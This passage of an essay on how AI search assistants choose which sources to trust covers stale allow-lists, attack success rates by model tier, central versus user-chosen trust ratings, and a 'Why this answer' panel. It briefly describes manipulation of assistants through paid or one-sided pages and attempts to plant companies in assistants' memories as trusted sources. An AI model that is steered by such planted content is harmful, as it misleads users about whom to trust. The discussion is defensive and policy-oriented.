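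Lists also go out of date. If a domain expires and a spammer buys it, an old allow-list will still admit it. Frequent reviews would catch more of these changes, but they cost money, and a small developer is likely to copy someone else's list and not update it.

Cheaper models may also give users less protection. In SearchGEO, the attack success rate was 12.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 6.4% for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. Chen and colleagues warn that users who choose a cheaper tier can end up with a less safe model without knowing it. They want basic checks on sources in every tier, but methods that read each page separately need more computing, which may be hardest to justify in the cheapest products.

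### Who decides which sites to trust

The best argument for central ratings is that a search company can see patterns no user can, such as one account promoting dozens of unrelated businesses. Wen and colleagues want AI platforms to demote or exclude sources that hide paid influence, much as search engines penalise link spam, and to use trust scores to reward sources that disclose it. They also want answers to carry a label, but only when the evidence has a clear commercial connection, such as an affiliate link, because false alarms could hurt honest publishers.

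These measures address accurate but one-sided pages, which the technical defences miss. A seller's page can omit every competitor without making a false claim. A contradiction check then gives no grounds for rejecting the page, and a reader may not realise that the seller paid for it.

Central ratings also give the rater power over publishers, as the dispute over Google's penalties for rented reputation showed. Ratings of political news would be even more contentious. Professional raters largely agree with one another, but a party whose favourite outlets score badly may see that agreement as a shared bias. Using a language model as the rater wouldn't resolve that objection, since most of the models Yang and Menczer tested had a political skew.

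Wen and colleagues want to counter this concentration of power with contestability, meaning that people can understand and challenge how a system chose its recommendations. Citations aren't enough, because they don't show which pages the system left out. The researchers propose a "Why this answer" panel and a button that shows alternative evidence from a separately built set of results. They also want regulators to require companies to disclose in general terms how they decide which sources are eligible.

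Their argument supports giving users some control over trust ratings, though they don't propose that users set their own. A pharmacist could add a specialist journal that a general list omits, and people who disagree about political news could choose different raters. An attacker would also have to get past many lists instead of one.

But users can be fooled too. Some companies already try to plant themselves in assistants' memories as trusted sources, and a user-set list would give them another target. Most people also lack the time to rate websites, so the default list would still determine what they see. The platform could reasonably handle deception, such as impersonation and networks of fake sites, while users choose among raters on questions where honest people disagree. The platform would still have to show what it excluded so that users could check whether it was excluding only deceptive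 sources.
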